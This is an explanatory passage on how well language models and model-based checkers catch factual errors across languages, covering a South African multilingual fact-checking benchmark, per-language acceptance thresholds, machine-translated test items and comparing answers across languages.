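A developer can also ask another model whether a statement is true, instead of reading the first model's internal signals. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested this in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. The researchers took statements from South African government pages and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert the same error in both language versions, such as a different department, date, place or amount. Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters then judged 3,500 statements in each language, half of them false.

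The average F1 score was 8.5 points lower in isiXhosa than in English and 16.1 points lower in Sepedi, with the other two languages in between. The models missed 21.7% of the false statements that they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only 4.7% of the true ones that they had accepted in English.

Ralethe and Buys interpret this as greater scepticism towards English statements. The models may instead answer "true" by default when they don't understand a statement, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, a checker like this fails mainly by accepting false statements, which an overall accuracy figure wouldn't show.

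Wrong numbers were the easiest errors to catch. For Gemma 3, the F1 score for these was 83% in the South African languages, compared with 68% for wrong names of people and organisations. Numerals look the same in all these languages, while a name may require knowledge that the model can't recall.

When the researchers supplied relevant facts from a database, the average gap with English fell by about half, from 12.6 to 6.4 points, according to the published scores for each language, though the paper gives a reduction of 59%. The researchers describe this improvement as an upper limit, because a real search would often return the wrong facts or none. The inserted errors are also neater than natural ones. A model writing in Sepedi might produce a sentence on another subject or several errors at once, and the test doesn't show whether a checker would notice such errors.

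### Separate thresholds and second languages

A developer can use questions with known answers to set a separate threshold for accepting answers in each language. In the benchmark of decision models, Du and colleagues aimed for 95% accuracy on accepted answers. They reached 93.7% with 50 graded items per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500, so a few hundred items were enough to come close to that target.

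The larger problem is that the program has to reject more answers to restore 95% accuracy. The share it could accept fell from 85% in English to 73% on average across languages and 60% in Tamil, so a person or another system would have to handle 40 of every 100 Tamil requests. This is partly because confidence also ranks answers less well in Tamil, where AUROC was 85.3% compared with 89.5% in English, and moving the threshold can't fix that.

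Test items translated by a language model turned out to be easier than items translated by people. On a reading test, the models' accuracy in Tamil was 15.3 points below English with human translations but only 6.2 points below with machine translations. If a developer without Tamil data set a threshold using a machine-translated English test, it would probably be too lenient for text written by Tamil speakers.

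People using a chatbot usually can't see its probabilities or internal numbers, but they can ask the same question in a second language. This can expose a mistake that the model repeats every time it is asked in the first language. In the test by Datta and colleagues, for example, Llama 70B gave three different capitals for Irion County, which couldn't all be right.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions in Urdu and gets 30 wrong, giving the same wrong answers each time it is asked. Its English answers differ from 26 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. A user who accepts only matching answers keeps 64, of which 60 are right, so accuracy among the accepted answers is about 94%, up from 70% for the full set. Repeating the questions in Urdu would not have exposed any of the errors. The benefit of comparing languages depends on how often both lead to the same mistake.

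A mismatch between answers in two languages shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. The answer in the fact's original language will often be more reliable, but the user may not know which language that is. Even a vote across many languages can reject the one correct answer, as Diskind and colleagues found. The user also has to recognise the same name in two scripts and word the question clearly enough in the second language for the model to interpret it correctly.
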